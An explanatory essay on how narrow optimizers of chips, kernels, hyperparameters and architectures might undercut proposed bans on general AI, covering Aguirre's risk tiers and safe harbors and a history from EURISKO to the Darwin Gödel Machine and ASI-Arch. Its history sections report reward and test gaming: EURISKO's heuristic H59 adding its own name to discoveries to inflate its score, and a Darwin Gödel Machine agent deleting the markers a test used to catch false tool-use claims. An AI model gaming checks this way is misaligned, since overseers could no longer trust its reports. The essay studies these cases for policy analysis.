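# How narrow AI optimizers of chips, code and training could get around a ban on general AI

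## What a ban on autonomous, general and intelligent AI would leave permitted

A narrow optimizer is a program that searches by itself for better solutions to one kind of technical problem, such as where to place each part of a chip or how to make a piece of code run faster. General AI systems, which can write, reason and program across many subjects, run on these kinds of chips and code. This matters for law because some proposals would forbid or heavily burden the most powerful general systems while treating narrow ones far more lightly.

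Such proposals reached legislatures in September 2026. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which they define partly as AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", as Common Dreams reported in *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A program that only lays out chips does not meet that part of the definition, however good it gets. In Britain, Alex Sobel MP introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence on 8 September, according to *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* by Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI.

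Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, had already distinguished banned from permitted AI in enough detail to classify particular systems. Anthony Aguirre is a physics professor affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology. He argues that the most acute dangers come from AI that is highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once, a combination he calls the "triple intersection". He thinks governments should ban such AI and let people build almost everything else, which he calls "Tool AI".

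### How engineers build a general model

Nearly all current AI uses neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical structure containing numbers called weights, and the biggest systems have billions or trillions of them. To train a network, engineers feed it examples and compute a score, called the loss, for how badly it did. The training program calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then shifts the weights to reduce the loss. It repeats this step an enormous number of times. A large language model (LLM) is a general network trained this way to predict text and code, usually with further training afterwards.

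AI computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Aguirre estimated that the leading models of early 2025 were trained with about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. He reckons that if every person on Earth did one such calculation every five seconds without a break, matching that would take around a billion years.

AI chips do huge numbers of these sums at the same time. A large training run uses thousands of these chips, linked by very fast connections. Designing a chip involves deciding where each block of circuitry goes on the silicon and how the wires run between the blocks, which affects the chip's speed, size and power use.

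A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on such a chip, for example a matrix multiplication. How close the chip gets to its theoretical top speed depends heavily on the kernel, because the arithmetic units sit idle whenever data arrives late from memory. Two kernels that compute the same result can therefore take very different amounts of time.

Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose before training starts. The best known is the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. A rate that is too high can make training fail, and one that is too low wastes computation. Engineers rarely have a formula for the right value, so people or programs try several and compare the results.

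Optimizers often use either reinforcement learning or evolutionary search. In reinforcement learning, a program tries an action and receives a numerical reward, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Evolutionary search keeps a collection of candidate solutions. A program called an evaluator scores and ranks them, then the search discards the poor ones, alters or combines the good ones, and repeats the process. In some recent systems, an LLM proposes the alterations.

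Both methods need a way to score answers, but nobody has to know the right answer in advance. Engineering problems tend to come with good scores, such as running time or power draw. Aguirre himself thinks that for nearly any discrete, well-defined task a person can do, engineers could probably construct a score and train a narrow system to do it better than people. If he is right, developing AI involves plenty of tasks that narrow optimizers could do.

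### What counts as autonomous, general and intelligent

The definitions are in the *Appendixes* of *Keep the Future Human*, each with examples of systems that do and don't meet it. The examples include GPT-4 and o3, which are language models from OpenAI, and Siri, Apple's voice assistant. They also include two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and MuZero, which plays games.

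| Property | What makes it "strong" | Examples | Non-examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The system performs many-step tasks, or takes complex actions that matter in the real world, without significant human oversight, or people could easily make it do so | Autonomous vehicles and robots; financial trading bots | GPT-4; image classifiers |
| Generality | Wide scope, performance of tasks nobody specifically trained it for, and significant ability to learn new ones | GPT-4; MuZero | AlphaFold; autonomous vehicles; image generators |
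| Intelligence | Matches human experts on the tasks it does best (for a general system, across a broad range) | AlphaFold; MuZero; o3 | GPT-4; Siri |

A program that lays out chips as well as an expert engineer but can do nothing else is strong in intelligence, since the test is based on the tasks a system does best. It is weak in generality, for the same reason that AlphaFold is. Its autonomy is less clear. The program may work through thousands of candidate layouts on its own, which sounds like a many-step task without oversight, and the definition requires only that or complex action, not both. But its layout does nothing in the world until an engineer decides to use it, whereas a trading bot spends real money. The chip program is therefore strong in one property or two, depending on how a regulator reads "many-step tasks".

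MuZero learned chess, Go, shogi and a set of video games by one method, but DeepMind trained it separately for each. Aguirre still counts it as general. By that standard, a method that people retrain for each engineering problem might also be general rather than narrow. Aguirre also warns that greatly increasing any one of autonomy, generality and intelligence tends to increase the others.

### Which systems the rules would forbid

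Aguirre sorts AI into five risk tiers, RT-0 to RT-4, mostly by how many of the three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) are strong. Each tier has separate requirements for training and deployment. Several of these requirements involve a safety case, which is the developer's documented argument that the system is acceptably safe.

| Tier | Trigger | To train it | To deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|
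| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depending on risk and use, possibly a safety case for national authorities to approve |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | A safety case that bounds the risk of major harm, plus independent audits, both subject to approval |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Prior approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees bounded risk and meets set specifications, among them controllability and a kill switch nobody can remove |
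| RT-4 | More than 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP/s in operation | Forbidden until an international agreement lifts the cap | The same |

Only the bottom row is a prohibition. A developer who wants to train a system in the triple intersection needs approval beforehand, which the table allows for. Calling the scheme a ban on such AI is therefore shorthand, though fair. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), a sister version of the same tiers, also requires a mathematical proof at RT-3 that the system is controllable, including a proof that it will never resist being switched off. The institute also holds that nobody knows how to control such a system. Aguirre notes that engineers can currently prove such things only for simple properties of quite short programs. Together, these points imply that no developer could currently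 meet the requirement.

The two versions also differ in the lower tiers, which contain the optimizers. The Future of Life Institute places AlphaFold in Tier 1 and o3 in Tier 2, which agrees with Aguirre's definitions. But it would have national authorities audit every Tier 1 system before deployment, with testers attacking it from outside and inside, while Aguirre asks for a safety case only when the system's risk and use warrant one. The two also word the compute trigger differently. Aguirre's row covers any model that "also exceeds" the cap, which could suggest that only systems already in the triple intersection count. Elsewhere in the essay, though, he applies the limit to all AI models, so it is more sensible to read the row as covering any model above the cap.

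A narrow optimizer would be permitted in either RT-1 or RT-2. In RT-1, its developer can train it without telling anyone. In RT-2, the developer must register it and get a safety case and audits approved before deployment, which is a real burden.

The heavier duties apply to deployment, but a company may run an optimizer only on its own chips and code, with no outside customers. A statute would have to specify whether this counts as deployment. If it doesn't, a company could get the full benefit of an RT-2 optimizer while only having to register it.

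### The liability rules and their safe harbors

The tiers would need legislation and probably a new agency, so Aguirre also proposes a quicker measure, changing who pays for harm. In the US, an injured person must ordinarily show that the defendant was negligent, meaning they failed to take reasonable care. A few "abnormally dangerous" activities are instead subject to strict liability, which holds defendants liable even if they took reasonable care. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, gives the example of dynamite blasting, where debris may land somewhere unexpected even if the crew does everything right.

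Aguirre would have legislators assign AI in the triple intersection to this class. Liability would also be joint and several, so everyone responsible for the product would answer for the harm and they would divide the liability among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, and judges could halt activity that endangers the public. He hopes companies will respond by not building such systems until they can make them trustworthy.

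Safe harbors are the way out. A developer returns to ordinary fault-based liability on any one of these grounds:

- The system's compute, in training and operation, stays below a threshold at least ten times lower than the caps.
- It is weak, which means roughly below human expert level at its intended tasks.
- It is narrow, "having a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks and operations" for which its makers designed and trained it.
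- It is passive: even after modest modification, it has very little ability to act or carry out complex multistep tasks without direct human involvement.
- It comes with a guarantee of safety, security and control, through proof or through an analysis that finds negligible expected harm.

For most of these harbors, the developer writes a safety case, and an agency or an accredited auditor approves it. For the compute harbor, the developer only has to supply credible estimates of the computation involved.

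That difference matters for optimizers because narrow systems can take very little compute to train. Aguirre says AlphaFold used about one hundred-thousandth of the FLOP that went into GPT-4. He puts GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so AlphaFold used about 2 × 10²⁰, roughly five million times less than the training cap. The maker of an optimizer that small would not have to argue about what "narrow" means. The maker of an optimizer that relies on a large language model for its ideas may still have to, because training the language model takes far more compute.

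If a general system does harm, a court seems unlikely to trace the harm back to a narrow optimizer that wrote the kernels used to train it. Aguirre favours joint and several liability because AI has a long and complex value chain, and one could argue that the optimizer's maker is part of that chain. But the safe harbor protects the maker from strict liability for the optimizer, and Aguirre leaves the finer definitions to standards that companies, non-profits and government agencies would write together.

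A narrow system can still face stricter rules in Aguirre's scheme. He thinks an expert AI system for virology should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive, because of what people could do with its answers. He also favours forbidding systems that can autonomously improve themselves, though a program that writes better kernels for a different system does not obviously fit that description. But if virology is an exception, the scheme already includes the principle that a regulator may look beyond a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence to how its output is used.

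### AI that helps to build AI

Aguirre does discuss AI's part in making more AI. He calls it a crucial factor in understanding progress and sets out the feedback loop in a table. He writes of five stages, though the table has six rows.

| Stage | Timescale | What drives it | Status in March 2025 | What limits its pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Years | Success brings investment, which brings better hardware | Under way | The hardware development cycle |
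| Model development | 1–2 years | Human-led research with AI assistance | Active at the major laboratories | Complexity of training runs |
| Data generation | Months | AI systems produce synthetic training data | Beginning | Checking the quality of the data |
| Tool development | Days to weeks | AI systems write their own supporting software | Early experiments | Time to integrate software |
| Network self-improvement | Hours to weeks | Groups of AI systems invent "social" institutions | Unknown | Speed at which the models run |
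| Recursive improvement | Unknown | Systems at or above full human-level generality improve themselves | Not yet possible | Unknown |

The status column is out of date, but *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, still describes AI that fully builds its own successor as a possibility, not something that has already happened.

The table has no row for narrow optimizers, but they would affect its first two stages. Automated chip design would shorten the hardware cycle that holds back the first stage, and better kernels and hyperparameters would make the training runs of the second stage cheaper. These are the slow stages, where people are still in charge and progress takes years. Aguirre expects each stage to be capable of speeding up the ones after it, so gains in these two might also speed up the later stages. He compares the loop to the chip industry,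 where computers have helped people design the next generation of chips for decades. That history shows that narrow tools can improve the technology that produced them, but also that such a loop can run for a very long time at a fairly steady pace.

### The argument in steps

The worry about narrow optimizers can be put as three premises and a conclusion.

1. *A program can search without supervision and beat human experts at a technical problem while remaining narrow.* This is empirical. The five sections from "EURISKO, genetic programming and later programs that redesign themselves" to "Automated writing of GPU kernels" test the performance. "Whether today's best optimizers count as narrow" tests the narrowness.
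2. *Such a program falls outside the strictest rules.* This is a matter of reading the proposal, and the tiers and safe harbors above bear it out, as long as the first premise holds and the program stays under the compute cap.
3. *What the program produces makes a general system noticeably cheaper or quicker to build.* This is empirical too. "What a faster component does to the cost of training a general model" tests the size of the effect, and "Whether the gains compound" tests whether it grows.
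4. *So if regulators classify each system only by its own properties, they miss what an optimizer contributes to a system of another class.*

A general system built with narrow optimizers is still general, so it still needs approval under RT-3. But if the optimizers make training cheaper, more organisations can afford to break the rule, and they can do it with fewer chips, which are harder to notice. Optimizers also let developers train a more capable model within a fixed FLOP allowance, a problem that Aguirre acknowledges and that is discussed in "Compute caps as a limit on what optimizers can deliver". A country that stays out of the agreement can use the same tools.

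Aguirre deliberately leaves narrow tools permitted. He wants them to flourish because he believes they can deliver nearly all the benefits people hope to get from AI, especially in medicine and science. A program that makes AI chips faster also makes them faster for a hospital's diagnostic model. Tightening the rules on optimizers would therefore sacrifice some of these benefits, and the section "Rules aimed at the optimizers and at their use" discusses how much.

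The argument depends mostly on the third premise. If narrow optimizers cut the cost of a training run by a few per cent, the ban has a gap, but hardly one that justifies a law. A ban that exempts them would not stay effective for long, however, if they halved the cost every year and each year's gain made the next one easier.

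## EURISKO, genetic programming and later programs that redesign themselves

Programs that search for better designs have existed for about fifty years, and some of the early ones were also meant to improve their own methods. They are a first test of whether a narrow program can beat experts without supervision, and they give some idea of what happens when a program tries to improve itself.

In 1976 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat introduced AM, a program that looked for interesting mathematical concepts. AM started with ideas from set theory and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for what to try next. It rediscovered arithmetic and prime numbers. Haase (1987) recalled in *Discovery Systems* that AM had seemed to put super-intelligent machines within reach, but that no automated super-mathematicians followed. AM's heuristics suited the field it started in, but it could not find new ones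 for the fields it moved into. Lenat built a successor, EURISKO, to search for heuristics as well as concepts.

### How EURISKO worked

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program that stores every concept as a record with labelled fields, called slots. A record might represent a prime number, a weapon in a game or a heuristic. Because heuristics are records too, a heuristic that edits records can also edit other heuristics.

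Records also have worth scores from 0 to 1,000, which go up or down with experience. In a war game, for example, the energy gun's worth fell from 500 to 100 because cheap armour stopped it and the ships that carried it kept losing simulated battles.

The program ran in a loop:

1. It picked a topic, such as games or number theory. Each topic had an agenda, which is a list of proposed tasks ranked by the reasons for doing them.
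2. It took the top task and recalculated its rating. If the reasons had gone stale, the task dropped down the list and the next one got the same check.
3. It collected the heuristics relevant to the task and ran them within a limit on time and memory. These could create concepts, change existing ones or add tasks to an agenda.
4. It recorded how long the work took and what came of it. A failed task usually went back on the agenda, along with new tasks that might make it possible.

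EURISKO treated rewriting a heuristic as a task like any other. One of its heuristics was to generalise anything that had succeeded many times. In one run, this led EURISKO to change an "and" to an "or" in the preliminary condition of a successful rule that Lenat calls H12. The new version passed the preliminary check far more often but was truly relevant no more often than before, so EURISKO deleted it and generated several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One of them, which forbade replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, did well enough that EURISKO kept it permanently.

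Lenat also stored the main loop as editable records so that EURISKO could improve it too. He reports that every change the program made to the loop produced bugs. EURISKO could therefore improve some of the rules that guided its search, but not the procedure that ran them.

### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known result came from the Trillion Credit Squadron tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction game. Players designed a fleet of warships on a fixed budget. A fleet could have up to 100 different ships with about 50 parameters each, so there were far too many combinations to check one by one. The battles needed little tactical skill, so the better design usually won.

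Lenat typed in 146 concepts that described the game and supplied a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO changed the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and compared the winner with the loser. It then proposed rules that would have favoured the winner and tested them on recorded battles or on new fleets. At first it changed fleets at random, but the surviving rules increasingly determined which changes it tried.

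The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons. In a typical tournament battle, the enemy started with 20 ships and sank about 15 of EURISKO's in the first exchange, losing five. After two exchanges EURISKO had 70 ships left and the enemy had 11, and after five the enemy had none. Lenat entered the fleet in the 1981 national tournament in San Mateo, California, and won, though nobody connected with the program had played the game before. The organisers changed the rules to ban the fleet's oddest features. Lenat won again in 1982 with very fast ships that had no armour.

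Lenat supervised EURISKO's work. The program used 1,300 hours of computing time, and about every twelve hours he went through the results, removing heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding ones he liked, for a total of roughly a hundred reviews. He divided the credit 60/40 between himself and the program, and wrote that neither could have won the tournament alone. By his account, EURISKO produced all the innovative designs and identified most of the good ones, while he caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of time. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the more sceptical view that Lenat probably won the tournament himself, using EURISKO for simulations too tedious to do by hand.

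Outsiders can check some of this. The tournaments were public, and collins355 posted a listing of the 1981 fleet on a game publisher's forum, in *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*. It matches Lenat's figures of 96 ships, 75 of them of one type, but doesn't show how much of the design came from the program. For four decades nobody could inspect the code either. White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, reports finding it in a Stanford archive in November 2023, where a password had protected the files until Lenat's death. seveno4, in *EURISKO*, has since published a version that runs on a modern computer. People can now test how the program works, but repeating the tournament result would also require reproducing Lenat's nightly corrections.

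Lenat says that EURISKO found loopholes in the rules and little of use to a real navy. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO gave ships that needed 99 people a crew of 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. This is good play in a tournament, where the rules determine who wins. Engineers who test designs in a simulator instead of the real world have to worry about the same behaviour, because a design can score well just by exploiting the simulator's errors.

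### EURISKO's chip designs

Lenat also used EURISKO to design components for chips with several layers of circuitry. The program generated an arrangement of materials, worked out how it would behave electrically and checked whether that matched a useful function. At first it worked at the level of charges moving through silicon and quickly reinvented the standard transistor and diode. James Gibbons, the Stanford professor who served as the expert, decided that this level was too detailed, so he and Lenat switched to the level of paths along which current can flow, on the understanding that Gibbons could find a way to build anything interesting.

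Heuristics that favoured symmetry soon produced a device that computes two basic logical operations, NAND and OR, at the same time. It needs only seven small regions of material, and copies of it can be stacked in three dimensions. Lenat made it the building block of his layered chip designs.

This is an early case of a program designing parts for computers. The search took about ten times as much computing as the fleet designs did, and roughly one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting. Lenat's paper describes a design but gives no measurements from a manufactured device, so the result is weaker evidence than the tournament results, where opponents did their best to beat the fleet.

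### Why EURISKO stalled

AM and EURISKO both worked by making small changes to code in the programming language LISP. In AM, a short piece of code defined each mathematical concept. The code for "a set of sets", for example, tested whether something was a set and whether each of its members was also a set. If AM replaced "set" with "list" throughout, it got another sensible concept. Short LISP programs often correspond to meaningful mathematics, so random changes succeeded surprisingly often. As the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, the success rate fell.

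Heuristics were harder to alter usefully. Each consisted of an "if" part and a "then" part, some more than a page long, and changes almost always produced rubbish. Lenat and Brown conclude in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984) that learning new heuristics was much harder than Lenat had expected, and that how a program represents its knowledge is crucial to what it can discover. To address the problem, Lenat divided each heuristic among dozens of specialised slots. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, and changes began to produce useful rules again.

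However, every new field needs new slots. EURISKO defined some of them itself, about one for every seven heuristics it found, but people did much of this work. In mathematics, EURISKO ran for about 500 hours and produced a thousand further concepts, of which 200 were interesting and 11 were valuable new heuristics. None of the 11 was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory.

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO generated, H59, quickly reached a worth score of 999 without doing anything useful. Lenat found that whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. A safeguard in ordinary code would not have helped, because heuristics could edit that code too. Lenat eventually put a small part of the program where the rest could not change it.

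*When Will Machines Learn?* (Lenat, 1989) offers a broader explanation. It argues that people mostly learn things close to what they already know, and that EURISKO knew a tiny fraction of what a six-year-old does. By then Lenat had moved on to Cyc, a project to enter millions of everyday facts by hand. If he was right, a program that gets better at searching will still run out of discoveries if it has too little knowledge. But researchers had little evidence for testing his explanations. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody ran follow-up studies to find out what caused its successes and failures.

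### Genetic programming and evolved circuits

John Koza, also at Stanford, developed genetic programming, which needs far less knowledge. It applies evolutionary search to a large population of initially random programs. The evaluator's score is called fitness, and fitter programs are more likely to contribute to the next generation. Crossover swaps randomly chosen pieces between two of these programs, and mutation replaces a piece of one with new random code.

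Koza, Bennett and colleagues (1997), in *Automated Synthesis of Analog Electrical Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, used genetic programming to design eight circuits, including an electrical filter that had to let through signals below 1,000 cycles per second and block those above 2,000. Each program in the population was a set of instructions for growing a circuit from a trivial one by adding components or splitting wires. A standard circuit simulator calculated each candidate's output at 101 frequencies, and the fitness score added up the errors. Each generation contained hundreds of thousands of candidates.

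One run produced a ladder of repeated coils and capacitors, essentially the design that George Campbell of the American telephone company AT&T had patented 80 years earlier, in 1917. Nobody had given the program that design or any rules for making filters, and it ran without a person correcting it every night. Koza's team still chose the available components, the starting circuit and the fitness score.

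In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex describes evolving a circuit without a simulator, directly on a chip whose connections software can rearrange. The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000, using only 100 of the chip's cells and no clock. The computer loaded each of 50 candidates onto the chip, played the tones and measured how much the output voltages differed. After several thousand generations, a circuit separated the tones almost perfectly.

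Thompson then tried to find out how the circuit worked. He removed the cells that made no difference, but a few of the small group that remained had no connection through which they could affect the output. Yet the circuit failed or got worse without them, so they must have been influencing their neighbours through some physical side effect that chip designers normally try to suppress. Performance also dropped when he loaded the same design onto a different area of the chip. The search had scored candidates on one patch of silicon within a limited range of temperatures, and the winner depended on those conditions.

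A company that wants better chips needs a design that works on every copy, so a circuit like that is nearly worthless to it. Scoring candidates on several chips and at several temperatures solves this problem but requires more testing per candidate. Neither Koza's filter nor Thompson's circuit improved the next search. Better components could speed up evolutionary search only if someone built them into the computers that run it.

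### From proof to testing: the Gödel machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist working in Switzerland, proposed a program that could rewrite any part of itself safely. He called it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel. It contains a formal description of its own code, its hardware and what is known about its environment, together with a utility function, which is a score for how well it achieves its goals. One part of the program works on the current problem while another searches for proofs. The machine makes a change only once it has proved that

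expected utility if it switches now > expected utility if it keeps the old code and goes on searching.

The right-hand side includes any better rewrite the machine might find later, so the machine shouldn't adopt a small improvement that blocks a larger one. Adding a name to a list does nothing for the goal, so H59 would fail this test unless someone had written the utility function badly.

The proofs are hard to find. Aguirre's point that engineers can prove only simple properties of quite short programs applies here too. A proof also relies on its assumptions, so it gives no protection if the description of the environment is wrong. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that no one had found a feasible implementation until capable LLM agents appeared, and those newer systems relax the original idea.

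The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces proof with testing. It works on a coding agent, meaning an LLM together with the software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a loop with an archive of agents that starts with just one:

1. The system selects a parent from the archive. High benchmark scores raise an agent's chances, and having many offspring already lowers them.
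2. The parent examines records of its own failures, proposes a change and edits a copy of its code.
3. The system tests the copy on programming problems. It adds the copy to the archive if it still works and can still edit code, and otherwise discards it.

Because the archive retains weaker agents, a version that looks mediocre can later lead to a good one. Lenat was stopped by the fact that random changes to a long program nearly always break it. An LLM trained on large amounts of code can propose changes that make sense, so nobody has to divide the program into three-line pieces first. AlphaEvolve, covered in "Automated discovery of algorithms, from AlphaTensor to AlphaEvolve", also uses LLMs to propose changes to code.

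Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in open-source software, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The successful changes included better tools for editing files and a step that generates several solutions and compares them. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the modifications, performance improved less. This is the best evidence in this section that a program's improvements to itself can help it find further improvements.

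The LLM's weights never changed, so the whole gain came from the software around it. The rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive were also fixed. One run took about two weeks, largely because each new agent had to attempt many programming problems. The H59 problem also recurred in a side experiment meant to produce agents that would stop falsely claiming to have used their tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect false claims.

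Newer systems loosen some of these restrictions. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, rather than the agent alone, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). Hyperagents, a 2026 system, makes the procedure for modifying agents editable as well. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* credits it with gains across several fields. Lenat tried something similar when he let EURISKO edit its main loop, but the edits produced only bugs.

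None of these programs improved faster and faster without a person's help. EURISKO came closest, but it depended on Lenat's corrections and his choice of slots. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its scores, but its underlying LLM stayed the same. This record counts against the view that a program's improvement will accelerate as soon as it can edit itself. It is much weaker evidence about a system whose LLM also improves between rounds, which "Whether the gains compound" covers with explicit growth models. The Darwin Gödel Machine is also a doubtful example of a narrow optimizer, since a general language model writes its edits. Koza's and Thompson's programs were certainly narrow and needed no such model, but the circuits they produced were small.

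## Hyperparameter tuning, architecture search and learned optimizers

Koza's team had to run every candidate circuit through a simulator to score it. Programs that improve neural network training can use the loss from each training run as the score. They can search for better hyperparameters, a better architecture (the arrangement of layers and operations in a network) or a better rule for updating the weights. A developer can use any of these directly when training a general model, so improvements can lower the cost of building one.

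### Bayesian optimization

Each hyperparameter value an engineer tries requires a training run. Bayesian optimization reduces the number of runs by using earlier results to choose which setting to try next. It relies on a surrogate, a statistical model that takes little compute and estimates the loss for untried settings. For each setting, the surrogate produces a bell curve whose mean μ is the estimated loss and whose standard deviation σ measures the uncertainty of that estimate. The uncertainty is small near settings already tried and larger far from them.

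The program then computes each candidate's expected improvement. Let b be the lowest loss so far. A trial that comes in below b improves on it by the difference, and any other trial improves on it by zero. Averaging this over the bell curve gives

EI = (b − μ) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (b − μ) / σ.

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a value drawn from a standard bell curve is below z, and φ(z) is the height of that curve at z. The first term is larger for settings with a lower predicted loss, and the second is larger for settings where the surrogate's prediction is more uncertain.

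Suppose an engineer has tried three learning rates on a small language model. A rate of 0.0001 gave a loss of 3.40, 0.001 gave 3.20 and 0.01 gave 3.35, so b is 3.20. The surrogate makes these predictions for three new candidates:

| Learning rate | μ | σ | z | EI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0012 | 3.19 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.011 |
| 0.003 | 3.22 | 0.06 | −0.33 | 0.015 |
| 0.03 | 3.50 | 0.15 | −2.00 | 0.001 |

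The first candidate will probably beat 3.20, but only slightly. The third is unlikely to beat it. The program picks 0.003, although its predicted loss is slightly worse than the best so far, because its expected improvement is (3.20 − 3.22) × 0.369 + 0.06 × 0.377, or about 0.015. If the trial gives 3.15, that becomes the new b. The program then refits the surrogate to all four results and chooses again.

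People choose which hyperparameters to search and over what ranges, and the tuning program then runs unattended. It processes only settings and losses, so it is about as narrow as an optimizer can be.

Tuning helps most when the starting values are poor, so a developer who already tunes carefully has much less to gain. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe could make a model with 100 million weights train up to twice as fast. They changed one hyperparameter at a time instead of using a surrogate, but any method that found the same value would give the same gain.

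### Successive halving and population-based training

Successive halving saves computation by stopping bad trials early. Suppose there are 16 settings to test. The program trains a model with each for 1,000 steps, continues the best eight to 2,000 steps, the best four to 4,000, the best two to 8,000 and the last one to 16,000. That takes 48,000 steps in total, whereas training all 16 to the end would take 256,000.

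The method assumes that settings that do well early will also finish well, which is not always true. When Wen and colleagues compared update rules, the loss curves sometimes crossed several times as the learning rate fell towards the end of training. A program that discards half the settings too early can lose the best one for the same reason.

Population-based training runs a group of networks in parallel. At intervals, the program replaces a poor performer's weights and hyperparameters with copies from a better network, slightly alters the copied hyperparameters, and continues training. The best network has usually trained with a series of settings, such as a falling learning rate, that a search for one fixed value would never find. But training 20 networks takes roughly 20 times as much computation as training one.

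A company that can barely afford one training run of its largest model cannot use either method on that model, so it has to tune small models and use those settings for the large one.

### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

The best learning rate for a small model is usually too high for a large one. Each output of a layer is a weighted sum of its inputs, and a training step tends to change the weights in ways that push the sum in the same direction. With twice as many inputs, the sum therefore changes twice as much at the same learning rate. If the layers are wide enough, training becomes unstable.

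Maximal update parametrization, or μP, corrects for this. It sets each layer's initial weights and learning rate so that one training step changes the layer's output by about the same amount at any width. With Adam, a common update rule, doubling the number of inputs to a layer means halving its learning rate. If 0.004 works best with 256 inputs, an engineer would use 0.0005 with 2,048.

Greg Yang and colleagues tested this kind of transfer in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). They tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its settings to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights, according to *Towards Guided Descent* (2025). The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model. People worked out μP mathematically, but it makes automated search far more useful, because a search run only on small models can improve the training of a model more than a hundred times larger.

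The transfer has limits. *Towards Guided Descent* warns that batch size (how much data goes into each step), training length and architecture may all need separate choices. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that μP also helps with newer update rules, but that for some of them the best learning rate still drifts at realistic widths unless engineers add further corrections. Muon is one of these newer rules, and in the experiments in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025), a learning rate tuned for it at width 128 was no longer the best for wider networks.

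Small errors in these settings can waste a lot of compute. Qiu and colleagues point out that language models improve so slowly with added compute that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute.

### Architecture search, from reinforcement learning to ASI-Arch

Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google introduced neural architecture search by reinforcement learning in 2016. A network called the controller generated descriptions of other networks. The program trained each described network, measured its accuracy and used that as the controller's reward. A search on a small image-recognition task trained 12,800 networks, using 800 graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common AI chips) at a time. Later methods reduced the computation needed by letting candidate networks share weights, so the program no longer had to train each one from scratch. People still had to specify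 in advance which layers and connections the search could combine.

ASI-Arch, a system from a group centred on Shanghai Jiao Tong University, removes that restriction by having an LLM write the code for each new architecture. Xu, Liu and colleagues applied it to linear attention in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025). In most language models, an operation called attention compares each piece of text with every earlier piece, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Linear attention instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the work only doubles. The summary loses detail, and researchers compete to find designs that lose less.

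ASI-Arch works in a loop:

1. An LLM gets summaries of earlier experiments, along with relevant notes from a collection based on about 100 human papers. It proposes a design and writes the code.
2. The system rejects designs that are too similar to earlier ones and code that breaks basic rules, such as code that lets a model see the words it should be predicting.
3. It trains a model with 20 million weights on a billion tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word) and computes a fitness score. One third of the score depends on the loss, one third on benchmark results, and one third on another LLM's opinion of the design's novelty, efficiency and elegance.
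4. An LLM analyses the result and adds its conclusions to the shared record.

The search ran 1,773 such experiments, and 1,350 candidates beat DeltaNet, the human design it started from. Xu and colleagues retested about 150 of them at 340 million weights and counted 105 as state of the art. They trained the top five at 1.3 billion weights. The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

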